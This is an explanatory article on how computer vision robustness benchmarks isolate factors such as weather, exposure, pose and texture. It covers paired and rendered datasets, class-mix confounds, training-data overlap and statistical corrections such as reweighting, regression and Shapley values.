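*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger study by a group that included members of the same team. They took photographs from 50 classes found in both ImageNet and ObjectNet, cropped them to the object and showed them for 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds. Viewers chose one of the 50 class names. The study collected 200,382 answers on 4,771 photographs.

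With 10 seconds to look, people in the laboratory were nearly 100% accurate, and people online were about 10 percentage points lower, perhaps because they were more distracted. People were as accurate on ObjectNet as on ImageNet, and the two datasets had similar proportions of photographs that people could recognize at a glance. Badly taken or mislabelled photographs therefore can't explain much of the classifiers' drop in accuracy. But the cropping removed most of the clutter, so the study doesn't measure how well people recognize objects in whole ObjectNet scenes.

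The gap in classifiers' performance between the two datasets was larger for photographs that people took longer to recognize. In most model families, larger versions closed the gap on easy photographs but hardly at all on difficult ones. CLIP models were the exception and improved on both.

Mayo and colleagues also found no correlation between ImageNet-X's factor labels and how long people needed to recognize an object. In the photographs that took longest, the object was often poorly lit, partly hidden or unusual for its class. ObjectNet's instructions didn't control any of these factors.

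## Repeat photographs and rendered images that change one thing

Two ObjectNet photographs of teapots usually show different teapots. If someone photographs one teapot twice and changes only the lighting, differences between teapots can't explain why a classifier gets one photograph right and the other wrong. This kind of design pairs every photograph with another of the same object or scene in a different condition.

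Pairing also reduces sampling error. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 clear-weather photographs right and 740 of 1,000 snowy ones, a fall of 6 points. If the two sets show unrelated scenes, the standard error of the fall is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 1,000), or 1.9 points. If they show the same 1,000 scenes, the fall depends only on the scenes where the result changed. If 80 answers go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the standard error is √(100 − 60²/1,000) / 1,000, or about 1 point. Researchers can also look through the 80 scenes to find out what went wrong.

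Early sets of this kind were photographed in studios. The Amsterdam Library of Object Images (ALOI, 2005) contains photographs of 1,000 small objects, taken on a turntable at steps of 5 degrees and under lamps in different positions. For iLab-20M (2016), Borji and two colleagues placed toy vehicles on a turntable under an arch of 11 cameras, and also varied the lighting, focus and printed background. CURE-OR (2018) contains photographs of 100 everyday objects in five orientations, taken with five devices and then digitally altered with blur, noise and other damage. Studio sets control nearly every factor, but their images don't closely resemble everyday scenes such as a bus in traffic.

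### The same road in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Weather is hard to reproduce in a studio, but researchers can photograph the same road in different conditions. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues (2021) recorded video from a car in Switzerland in fog, rain and snow and at night, then drove every route again in clear daytime weather. They selected 4,006 frames, about 1,000 for each condition, and paired each with a clear daytime frame from the same place.

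They found the partners by GPS. For each route, a program aligned the two position logs to minimize the total distance between matched points. Aligning the whole route works better than picking the nearest point for each frame, which can produce wrong matches where the car passed the same spot twice.

The photographs in each pair differ in traffic as well as weather, and they may also differ in the sun's position and in how much leaf the trees carry. *BTSeg* (2023) describes the pairs as only approximately aligned, and its experiments used between 277 and 370 of the 400 training pairs for each condition. Sakaridis and colleagues also changed the camera's position, mounting it behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, but in front of the windscreen at night and for the clear recordings. A fall in accuracy in rain therefore includes the effect of photographing through wet glass.

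Researchers mostly use ACDC for semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel a class, such as road, sidewalk or car. For each class, the intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the model and the annotator assigned to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them did. The mIoU is the mean of this ratio over ACDC's 19 classes.

ACDC's clear-weather partner photographs help separate the effect of bad weather from that of a new camera and new roads. Sakaridis and colleagues tested DeepLabv2, a network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs taken in good weather. It scored 65.1% on other Cityscapes photographs and 38.0% on ACDC's bad-weather ones. It scored 51.7% on the clear partners, so about half of the 27-point drop appeared without bad weather. The split is approximate because only a quarter of the clear partners in the test set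 have labels.

The table gives mIoU by condition for five models trained on Cityscapes. The first three rows come from Sakaridis and colleagues. The last two come from *Mamba as a Bridge* (2025) and are for models that use DINOv2, a foundation model trained on 142 million unlabeled photographs.

| Model | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
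| HRNet | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| Rein (DINOv2) | 79.5 | 55.9 | 72.5 | 70.6 |
| SET (DINOv2) | 80.1 | 57.3 | 74.8 | 73.7 |

The two papers may not have tested on the same ACDC photographs, so comparisons within a row are safer than between rows. All five models score lowest at night. The DINOv2 models score far higher than the older networks in every condition, but Rein still scores 24 points lower at night than in its best condition, compared with 25 for DeepLabv3+. The older networks score highest in rain, and the DINOv2 models score highest in fog.

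The conditions also come from different roads, so some of these differences could be due to the streets. Researchers could correct for that by subtracting each condition's score from the score on its own clear partners, but Sakaridis and colleagues report only a single segmentation score for all the partners together.

Models score lower at night partly because the photographs lack information. When annotators couldn't make out a region, they identified it from the clear partner and the original video, so some labels cover pixels that nobody could identify from the photograph alone. Sakaridis and colleagues also calculated scores that credit a model for flagging those pixels as unreadable. For versions of DeepLabv3+ trained separately on each condition, this raised the night score from 59.2 to 67.1 and the rain score from 73.5 to 75.0, narrowing the gap from about 14 points to 8.

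Another part of the low night score has little to do with darkness. DeepLabv3+ scored 25.0 at night after training on Cityscapes and 59.2 after training on ACDC's night photographs. Training on ACDC's rainy photographs, all from daytime, gave a night score of 46.0, and training on its foggy photographs gave 40.7. Roughly half of the improvement therefore didn't require any night photographs, presumably because the network adapted to the camera and to poor visibility in general. In a similar comparison, *LiDSeg* (2026) reports that small, fast networks scored up to 12 points higher at night when trained on all four conditions than when trained on night alone.

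The best recent scores come from models trained on photographs of bad weather. In *ICM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached 75.7% on the ACDC test set using DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with labelled photographs from Cityscapes and unlabelled ones from ACDC. Their method takes patches the model is sure about, such as a clear stretch of road, pastes them over patches of the same class it is unsure about, and trains the model to give the same answer as before. The best model that Sakaridis and colleagues trained on ACDC's own labels scored 78.4%, so labels for bad weather now add little. Li and colleagues report gains mainly in fog and snow, and suspect that the method helps less on very dark nights, when sky and trees look alike.

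### Closer pairs, and no pairs

*WeatherProof* (2024) criticizes ACDC's pairs because the scene differs between the two photographs. Its 174,000 images come in pairs so similar that the same labels apply to both images. The paper therefore attributes any difference in performance between the two images to the weather.

Closer pairs limit which weather can change. WeatherProof's paired photographs share their labels, and one of its ten classes is snow-covered terrain, so any snow on the ground must appear in both photographs and only the falling snow can differ. In ACDC, a snow photograph can show snowfall, snow cover or both, while its partner shows neither. A "snow" score therefore measures something different in each dataset. WeatherProof also mixes weather effects within its test set, so a score gap there is not always due to one kind of weather.

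The pairs are also useful for training. *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (2026) reports an mIoU of 69% on WeatherProof after training on clear images alone and 79% after adding the bad-weather ones. Most of the gain probably came from the weather rather than from having more images, because the added images showed almost the same scenes.

WildDash 2 contains difficult road photographs from around the world, grouped by hazard but not paired. The original WildDash had only 70 validation and 156 test photographs, in ten groups such as blur, lens distortion and interference from the windscreen, according to *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Ladder-DenseNet Models* (2018). WildDash 2 has about 5,000 labelled photographs. *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) explains that the benchmark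 measures how much hazards such as underexposure, motion blur and airborne particles reduce a model's output quality. The benchmark also includes photographs unrelated to driving, to test whether a model can detect them.

WildDash 2 covers more countries and more kinds of visual hazards than ACDC because it didn't require driving each road twice. But a photograph with motion blur may come from a different country and a busier street than one without. So if a model does worse on the blurred photographs, WildDash 2 can't show how the model would have done on the same streets without the blur.

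### Photographing photographs

Light and camera settings are easier to control than weather. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed ImageNet photographs on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 pictures of 2,000 original photographs from 200 classes. Every picture of a given original shows the same object in the same pose against the same background.

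The pictures vary in lighting, with two ceiling lamps on or off, and in three camera settings. ISO sets how strongly the camera amplifies light, and a high value adds noise. Shutter speed sets how long light reaches the sensor, and aperture sets how wide the lens opens. The test set uses three values of each setting, for 27 combinations, plus five pictures taken with automatic exposure.

A screen gives off its own light, so the lamps affect it less than they would a real object. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using real objects or printed photographs. The effect of the lamps also depends on the camera settings. With automatic exposure, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points in the four models they compared, but with fixed settings it changed accuracy by up to 18.2 points.

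In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) made ImageNet-ES Diverse by replacing the screen with objects that don't emit light. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) specifies that these objects were printed pictures. The dataset has 192,000 photographs of 1,000 originals under six kinds of lighting. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original files | Screen, automatic exposure | Screen, average of 27 settings | Prints, automatic exposure | Prints, average of 27 settings |
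|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 60.0 | 65.5 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 35.3 |

OpenCLIP-h, a public model of the same kind as CLIP, is as accurate as DINOv2-g on the original files but 17 points less accurate on the prints with automatic exposure. Accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't reveal this difference, and the choice of photographs can't explain it, because both models received the same ones.

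The difference between the screen and print columns is harder to interpret, because the prints had six kinds of lighting rather than two and printing changes colours and contrast.

ResNet-50 did worse on photographs of the screen with automatic exposure than with an average manual setting, possibly because the camera's light meter misreads a bright screen in a dark room. With the best single manual setting, ResNet-50 reached 80.1% and DINOv2-g reached 94.2%, nearly its score on the original files. So the models can recognize most of these objects in photographs of a screen, and exposure causes most of the errors.

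Some of those errors are unavoidable. Baek and colleagues note that certain settings destroyed the features needed to identify the object. A nearly black photograph of a cat, for example, is still labelled "cat" even though nobody could recognise the animal. The averages over 27 settings include such pictures, so they understate how well the models cope with exposures in which a person could still identify the object. However, some of the settings that suited the models best produced pictures so bright that people struggled with them.

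Results on ImageNet-ES also suggest that training that protects a model against simulated noise and blur may not protect it against bad camera settings. Researchers often use such digital corruption as a convenient substitute for real damage. Baek and colleagues compared two versions of a ResNet-50, one trained with basic augmentation and the other with AugMix and a similar method added. The additions raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, whose damage is digital, from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Training on re-photographed images instead of any digital augmentation gave 55.8% on ImageNet-ES.

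The 2025 paper bases a method on this finding. The camera takes several pictures with different settings, and the classifier uses the one for which its confidence is highest. On the prints, this raised the accuracy of DINOv2-g from 62.8% to 82.9% and that of ResNet-50 from 17.6% to 43.3% without changing either model.

ImageNet-ES and its successor come close to isolating exposure, but they can't replace photographs of solid objects under different lights, because a print is flat. A lamp beside a real teapot leaves one side in shadow and puts a bright spot on the glaze. If the teapot is only a picture, the lamp just lights the paper unevenly, and the shadows in the picture stay where the original photographer's light put them.

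### Full control with rendered objects

A computer draws a rendered image from a 3D model, so researchers can change one thing and leave the rest of the scene exactly as it was. But a vision model may respond differently to rendered images than to photographs.

Abbas and Deny, in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, used this control to study rotation. Their dataset, ObjectPose, has 27,540 images of 17 objects, including a tank, a cannon and a jeep. They turned each object around one axis at a time and placed it on three backgrounds, two typical for the object and one plain grey. They compared the accuracy of 38 networks on the rotated objects with their accuracy on objects within 10 degrees of upright.

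Accuracy fell by 29.5 points on average. The smallest fall was 14.5 points, for a network trained on 300 million images, and the largest was 45.5. Rotations of 90 degrees were the hardest.

Abbas and Deny could also rotate the background separately from the object, which a photographer can't do with a real street. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright behind a rotated object, so they were apparently relying partly on the background. The strongest networks did better when the background turned with the object, and only they improved when Abbas and Deny removed the natural backgrounds. Because the same change of background helps some networks and hurts others, an average over all 38 would partly hide both effects.

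Rendering also allows a more controlled test of what happens when two factors change together. On OOD-CV, ResNet-50 did worse on photographs with both a new pose and a new context than its results for each factor predicted, but the combined photographs might have been more extreme. Abbas and Deny used the same objects throughout and multiplied a network's accuracy on rotated objects by its accuracy on resized ones. For most networks, the product was close to the measured accuracy when both changed. This makes it more plausible that differences between photographs caused some of the shortfall on OOD-CV, although rotation and size might combine differently from pose and context.

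The dataset has only seventeen objects, so each accounts for about 6% of it, and a thousand more views of the same tank would not show how well a model recognizes other vehicles. Abbas and Deny also picked objects that a ResNet-50 recognized over 90% of the time when upright, which leaves more room for accuracy to fall than an ordinary selection would.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka and Abbas, 2024) also tested people and vision-language models. People recognized the rotated objects well. Most of the vision-language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, did not, but Gemini 1.5 did very well. When people saw the images only briefly, their accuracy fell to the level of the image networks, which suggests that people need extra time to work out an unusual pose. All of these models are at least two years old, so the results don't show how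 current ones would do.

*PUG* (2023) covers more factors, using software made for video games. Its ImageNet version has 88,328 images of 724 3D models from 151 classes. It varies one factor at a time: the background, camera angle, lighting, or the object's orientation, size or texture. This takes 122 images per model. Rendering every combination would take millions of images per model, so this version can measure the effect of each factor alone but not how the factors interact.

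### Do rendered and real images agree?

Abbas and Deny repeated their pose test with real objects. They sampled 1,000 frames from each of ten classes in CO3D, a collection of videos made by people walking around everyday objects. For comparison, they used photographs of the same classes from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that mostly shows objects in their usual views. The networks were only 5.2 points less accurate on CO3D, and four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both.

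The fall was more than five times as large for the rendered objects. Rendering may exaggerate the problem, but the two tests also used different poses. Abbas and Deny point out that people who walk around an object may not film its strangest views. Someone circling a toaster sees its back but not its underside, and the toaster stays upright. The real test was also unpaired, since CO3D and ImageNetV2 show different objects. If the CO3D objects were easier to recognize, the effect of viewpoint would look smaller than it is.

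Artificial images can also be easier than real ones. At every setting, accuracy was higher on the AI-generated snow, rain and fog that Dünkel and colleagues tested than on OOD-CV's real weather photographs.

The CO3D test involved only viewpoint, so it can't show whether the factors would rank in the same order on real and rendered images. To find out, researchers would need to apply the same changes to real objects and to 3D scans of them, then test the same models on both. Until someone does this for several factors, rankings from rendered images are untested predictions about photographs.

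### Changes that have no partner

Some factors, such as shape, can't be changed between photographs of the same object. With real photographs, shape can only be studied by comparing different objects, as OOD-CV does, and two cars with different shapes will usually also differ in paint, wheels and age. Texture can be changed on the same car, but repainting it is expensive.

Rendering doesn't completely remove the difficulty of isolating shape, because changing an object's shape, unlike changing the lighting, can change its correct label. A designer can stretch a 3D car until its outline resembles a shoe, but someone still has to decide at what point it stops being a car.

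Even a physically possible change can bring others with it. Moving a real car from a street to a hotel lobby changes its surroundings, but also replaces daylight with lamps, puts new reflections on the paint and forces the photographer to stand closer. A renderer can change only the surroundings, keeping the daylight on the car in the lobby, but no camera could have taken the resulting image.

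## How cleanly a real photograph can isolate one factor

ResNet-50 correctly classified 83.9% of the ordinary photographs in OOD-CV-v2 and 67.6% of the photographs with new textures. The 16.3-point gap measures the harm from new textures only if texture is isolated, meaning the two sets differ in nothing else that affects accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues have claimed since the first version of OOD-CV that each unusual photograph differs from the training data in one nuisance factor and is similar in the others. For the drop in a model's performance to measure one factor's effect, four conditions must hold. The factors must be able to vary independently, and the people sorting the photographs must notice every unusual factor. The photographs with a new factor must otherwise resemble the IID test set, including in their mix of classes, and the factor must be new to the tested model.

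### What a drop adds together

An ideal test would give every unusual photograph an ordinary twin. If the photograph shows a car in zebra stripes, its twin shows the same car in plain paint, from the same position and at the same moment. Call the accuracy A on the IID test set, T on the twins and U on the unusual photographs. Then

A − U = (T − U) + (A − T)

T − U is the effect of the factor. A − T is the gap that would exist even if nobody had painted the car. It has three sources, so

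drop = effect of the factor + class mix + other factors + selection

A set can look harder because its class mix includes more photographs of difficult objects, or because another property, such as the object's size in the frame, varies along with the labelled factor. The way photographs were selected can also matter. For example, Zhao and colleagues took part of the pose and shape sets from PASCAL3D+, the source of the IID photographs, but found the texture, context and weather sets on the web. If web images tend to be of lower quality, those three factors will look harder than they are.

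Any of these terms can be negative, which could explain why the network that won the 2022 OOD-CV classification challenge did better on new textures than on ordinary photographs.

### How furniture can make texture look hard

Class mix is the easiest term to estimate, because Zhao and colleagues published the counts. Chairs, dining tables and sofas make up 51% of the texture photographs in OOD-CV-v2, 6% of the weather photographs and 22% of the IID test set. Suppose a classifier gets 70% of furniture and 88% of vehicles right, regardless of texture or weather. It would score 78.8% on the texture photographs (0.51 × 70% + 0.49 × 88%) and 86.9% on the weather photographs, so texture would look about 8 points harder than weather solely because of the class mix.

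| Photographs | Share of furniture | Accuracy of the imaginary classifier | Apparent drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID test set | 22% | 84.0% | – |
| Texture | 51% | 78.8% | 5.2 |
| Shape | 40% | 80.7% | 3.3 |
| Context | 25% | 83.4% | 0.5 |
| Pose | 14% | 85.6% | −1.6 |
| Weather | 6% | 86.9% | −2.9 |

The 70% and 88% accuracies are invented, but class mix may help explain why the factors rank differently in the two versions of OOD-CV. Furniture's share rose from 16% to 51% of the texture photographs and from 14% to 40% of the shape photographs, and fell from 26% to 14% of the pose photographs. At those accuracies, these changes alone would lower the texture score by 6.4 points and the shape score by 4.8, and raise the pose score by 2.2. ResNet-50's scores changed by −8.6, −4.5 and +2.3. The match may be partly luck, and accuracies for each class would show whether furniture is that much harder.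 Class mix doesn't explain the 13.6-point fall for context, where furniture's share hardly changed.

ImageNet-X has a similar imbalance. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that photographs of dogs vary more than others in pose and background, but less in pattern, colour and shape, while those of clothing and household goods vary more in pattern and colour, but less in pose. The error ratio for pose therefore depends partly on how well a model recognizes dogs.

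### Factors that change together

As Zhao and colleagues assume, the components of a 3D scene can largely vary independently, since a car of any colour can stand in snow or sunshine. Their effects on the image are much less independent, because falling snow lowers the contrast of everything behind it and snow on the bonnet hides the paint. A photograph categorised under weather therefore often has a partly hidden texture too, and a different background wherever snow covers the road.

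Whether this matters depends on the question. Someone estimating how many more errors a delivery robot will make in winter should count the paint hidden by snow as part of the effect of snow, because snow and hidden paint occur together, but a researcher can't use the weather score to find out whether the network fails because of low contrast or missing texture.

Odd textures often come with odd shapes because people who restyle a vehicle, for example to make a motorbike look like Batman's, tend to change the bodywork as well as the paint. Unlike snow, which physically covers paint, the new texture doesn't cause the other change. Errors caused by the new shape therefore don't belong in the texture score, whichever question is being asked.

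Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report that several ImageNet-X labels tend to occur together: colour with pattern, an unusual shape with an unusual subcategory, and a large object with a partial view. An object that fills the frame is more likely to extend beyond it.

OOD-CV's manual filter is meant to remove photographs in which two factors are new. It has to be thorough because those photographs are much harder. In the second version, ResNet-50 scored 45.7% when shape and texture were both new. Suppose one in ten texture photographs also has an unnoticed new shape, and ResNet-50 scores 45.7% on those too. Its accuracy on the rest would be 70.0%, and the drop due to texture alone would be 13.9 points instead of 16.3.

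Thorough filtering would also exclude a car half buried in a snowdrift, because the snow changes its outline and hides nearly all its paint. The remaining photographs have tidier snow and show a clearly visible car on a recognizable road. They come closer to isolating weather, but are probably less like the conditions in which cars are hardest to recognize.

### Different properties under the same name

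OOD-CV, ImageNet-X and ObjectNet give different results for how much pose matters, and the two that label texture also give different results for how much texture matters. "Pose" and "texture" mean different things in different benchmarks.

| | OOD-CV | ImageNet-X | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | An orientation missing from the training set | A different pose, or a different position in the frame, from three prototypes | Random rotations and viewpoints |
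| Texture | Any unusual surface | An unusual surface, with separate labels for colour and pattern | Not controlled |
| Measure | Drop from the IID test set | Error rate relative to all photographs | Gap between the best and worst conditions |
| Result for pose | 11.4 points in the first version, 7.8 in the second | Ratio below 1 | 20 points for rotation and 15 for viewpoint, both inflated by chance |
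| Result for texture | 9.0 points in the first version, 16.3 in the second | Ratio of about 2 | – |

Pose covers different kinds of variation in ImageNet-X, OOD-CV and ObjectNet. In ImageNet-X, a chair in the corner of a photograph counts as a difference in pose, even if it faces the camera in the usual way. In OOD-CV, the same chair would have an ordinary pose, and cropping the photograph to its bounding box removes the difference in position. In ObjectNet, the chair might be upside down, because Barbu and colleagues assigned rotations at random. A model could plausibly do well on pose in ImageNet-X and poorly on it in ObjectNet.

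The definition of texture matters even more. OOD-CV has no separate label for patterns, so a zebra-striped car counts as having a new texture. In ImageNet-X the stripes would count as a pattern, and texture is left for cases such as a shorn sheep. Texture is the top factor for 283 ImageNet-X photographs, pattern for 5,938 and colour for 6,138. Texture is one of the hardest factors in ImageNet-X, but it would be unremarkable if it were merged with pattern and colour, as the three roughly are in OOD-CV. The original texture photographs would make up 2.3% of the merged factor, and its error ratio would be about 1.03 if models made errors at their average rate on patterns and colours. The true ratio is probably lower, because Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that models do relatively well on both.

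Researchers could separate disagreements about definitions from real differences between the photographs by filling in ImageNet-X's form for the photographs in OOD-CV.

### Whether the factor is new to the model

Zhao and colleagues define "new" relative to PASCAL3D+, but some of that dataset's photographs come from ImageNet, which their classifiers had already trained on. That earlier training data may therefore have included the photographs they removed for resembling the test set, as well as the poses and shapes they held out.

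The problem is larger for models that train on web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M for pictures similar to those in ImageNet-C, whose digital damage includes artificial weather, and easily found them. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train versions of CLIP. On a standard measure of distance between sets of images, based on a network's features, ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, while their own set of highly artificial distortions was about 70 away.

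Li and colleagues also take the difficulty of their images as a sign of novelty, since models did much worse on them than on ImageNet-C. This is weaker evidence because they made the set hard on purpose, choosing the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a particular vision model would do no better than guessing.

They suspect that web-trained models have already seen every realistic kind of image damage, so they chose distortions that rarely occur in photographs, such as mosaics and glitches. A benchmark of real photographs can't avoid familiar damage this way, especially if the photographs come from the web.

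Photographs that researchers take themselves are less likely to have close copies online. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* found no near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 18,574 ObjectNet photographs and 5 for the 7,500 in ImageNet-A, but 1,553 for the 50,889 drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. Retraining CLIP without any web image that was closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet's training set lowered accuracy from 44.0% to 43.7% on ObjectNet, from 23.3% to 23.0% on ImageNet-A, and from 50.2% to 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch.

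However, removing near-copies of test images from the training data can still leave other images of the same type. After the researchers removed the images closest to six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were still drawings, paintings or similar renditions. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tried to remove all renditions in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to tell natural images from renditions, and used it to select 57 million natural images. They then trained one CLIP model on these and another on 57 million images drawn at random from the same web collection.

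| Test images | CLIP trained on natural images | CLIP trained on a random mix |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 39.7% | 37.0% |
| Renditions | 17.8% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained none. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions brought accuracy back to 40.8%. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to renditions therefore came from training on other renditions, even when the training set had no close copy of the test image.

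This experiment separates only natural images from renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues classified images mainly by texture, counting those with fine surface detail as natural and those with flat or simplified surfaces as renditions. Texture is therefore the OOD-CV factor closest to this difference, although a sketch also differs from a photograph in colour and outline. The researchers expect the result to hold for other categories if someone can label enough examples to train a classifier. Snow looks feasible because people can easily tell whether a photograph shows it. Unusual poses would be harder because they differ for every class. Training took several days on a single machine with four or eight graphics processors.

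The absence of near-duplicates for ObjectNet therefore doesn't show that upside-down frying pans are new to CLIP. For a model trained on the web, a factor score measures how well it handles a rare or difficult kind of photograph, rather than a kind it has never trained on.

### Comparing two models on the same photographs

The best defence of factor-labelled benchmarks is that researchers often want to compare models rather than factors. If two models classify the same texture photographs, both get the same furniture, odd shapes and mistaken labels, so neither can score higher because its photographs were easier. A single model's texture and weather scores come from different photographs, so one score may be higher because its photographs were easier for reasons unrelated to texture or weather.

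When two models are tested on the same texture photographs, the higher-scoring one is better on that set, but texture may not be the reason. The imaginary classifier that scores 70% on furniture and 88% on vehicles can be compared with a second that scores 82% on furniture and 84% on vehicles. Texture and weather have no effect on either. They are almost tied on OOD-CV-v2's IID test set, at 84.0% and 83.6%. The second leads by 83.0% to 78.8% on the texture photographs, and the first leads by 86.9% to 83.9% on the weather photographs. A developer might conclude that one is robust to texture and the other to weather, when they differ only in how well they recognize furniture and vehicles.

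When two models are compared on the same photographs, biases in the photographs cancel out if they affect both models equally. That is most plausible when the models have the same training data and similar accuracy on every class, such as one network trained with and without AugMix. It is least plausible when CLIP is compared with a network trained on ImageNet, because photographs unlike anything in one model's training data may resemble images in the other's. If CLIP scores higher, it handles these photographs better, but that may be because it was trained on similar images, not because it is better at handling unfamiliar ones.

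### Pairs, weights and regression

Paired photographs of the same scene remove differences in class mix and most differences in selection, but they take a lot of work to collect and can't isolate shape. Researchers could approximate them with less work by using OOD-CV's pose annotations to match every car in snow with a car of similar shape and orientation in ordinary weather. Lighting, camera quality and paint would still differ within each pair.

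Reweighting needs only the class labels. It gives some photographs more weight so that two sets have the same effective mix of classes. In the furniture example, it would remove all the false drops.

The IID test set has at least 123 photographs of every class, so researchers could easily weight it to match the class mix of each factor's set. But most of the weight in the weather drop would then fall on vehicles, and half the weight in the texture drop would fall on furniture. To compare factors, researchers would need to weight every set to the same class mix. If they used the IID mix, each of the 12 sofas in new weather would count almost nine times as much as in a plain average. With the invented accuracies, the standard error of the weather score would rise from about 0.9 to 1.7 points.

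Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a more formal version. They compare two datasets over a shared distribution that favours cases common in both. If p(z) and q(z) are the shares of cases with property z in the two datasets, the weight of z is proportional to

p(z)q(z) / (p(z) + q(z))

The method then splits the change in error into three parts: moving from the first dataset's mix of z to the shared mix, switching datasets while keeping the shared mix, and moving from the shared mix to the second dataset's mix. If z is the class, the second part is the drop that remains after accounting for class mix.

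The weight is zero for anything missing from either dataset. The first version of OOD-CV has no furniture in new weather, so the middle part would cover vehicles only. Researchers could add pose and object size to z to remove more differences, but they couldn't add weather, because then the snowy and ordinary photographs would have no values of z in common. The middle part would still include the effects of any unrecorded property. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) adds that many methods of this kind don't give confidence intervals, which matter when labelled data are scarce, as they are for furniture photographed in snow.

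Regression can use several factor labels at once, which suits ImageNet-X because its annotators could tick more than one. If e is the probability that a model misclassifies a photograph, a logistic regression would fit

log(e / (1 − e)) = a + class + b₁ × pose + b₂ × texture + …

where each factor equals 1 if the annotator ticked it and 0 if not. The coefficient b₂ estimates how much texture raises the odds of an error among photographs of the same class with the same other ticks. It would draw on all 878 photographs with a tick for texture instead of the 283 in which it is the top factor.

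The coefficients would be less certain for factors that usually appear together, such as shape and subcategory. The formula also assumes that each factor multiplies the odds of an error by the same amount regardless of which other factors are present, and OOD-CV's results for combined factors cast doubt on that. Researchers could add a term for every pair of factors, but sixteen factors make 120 pairs, and some pairs are rare. If texture and object blocking are independent, for example, only about four of the 50,000 photographs have both.

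When factors amplify each other, there is no single correct way to divide the accuracy loss between them. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values, a concept from game theory, to average each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could occur. In OOD-CV-v2, a new pose and a new context together lower ResNet-50's accuracy by 40.4 points. If pose changes first, it accounts for 7.8 points and context for the other 32.6. If context changes first, it accounts for 18.8 points and pose for 21.6. The Shapley values are the averages, 14.7 points for pose and 25.7 for context.

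These shares add up to the whole drop, but every difference between the sets of photographs affects them. Dividing the drop among OOD-CV's five photographic factors would also require scores for all 32 combinations of new and ordinary factors. Zhao and colleagues report 12 of them: the IID test set, the five single factors, and the six pairs of a geometric and an appearance factor.

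## What factor-by-factor scores show about foundation models

Leading foundation models now correctly classify most photographs in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The table gives zero-shot accuracies from *Perception Encoder*, published in April 2025. Like CLIP, its successors PE-core (Meta) and SigLIP 2 (Google) learn by matching images with text.

| Model and size | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes |
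|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, base | 78.2% | 55.0% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| PE-core, base | 78.4% | 62.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 83.1% | 84.3% | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| PE-core, large | 83.5% | 89.0% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0% | 90.5% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| PE-core, largest | 85.4% | 92.6% | 88.2% | 79.0% |

In 2019, DenseNet-121 scored around 2% on ImageNet-A and ResNet-152 scored 29% on the 113 shared ObjectNet classes. The largest PE-core model scores 92.6% on ImageNet-A, above the 90% or so that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people. It does better on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, probably because ImageNet-A has 200 fairly distinct classes instead of 1,000. Some of its roughly 555 errors on ImageNet-A are probably on ambiguous or mislabelled photographs. More errors remain on ObjectNet, about 10,500 in 50,000 photographs.

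Models with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs can still differ more on hard ones. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested five encoders in the same way in September 2026. Their accuracy on ImageNet ranged only from 81.1% to 83.8%, but on ImageNet-A it ranged from 79.9%, for one of the paper's own models, to 90.2%, for the large PE-core.

Combining encoders can also raise accuracy on ordinary images while lowering it on unusual ones. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) added features from DINOv3 to the large PE-core encoder, which raised accuracy from 90.8% to 91.4% in the paper's standard tests. When the classifier was trained on 16 ImageNet photographs per class, the same addition lowered average accuracy on four shifted test sets from 82.8% to 81.8%.

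At base size, SigLIP 2 scores 1.7 points higher than PE-core on the shared ObjectNet classes but 7.4 points lower on ImageNet-A. The two models evidently fail on different photographs, but we can't tell from total scores whether those photographs differ in pose, background or something else.

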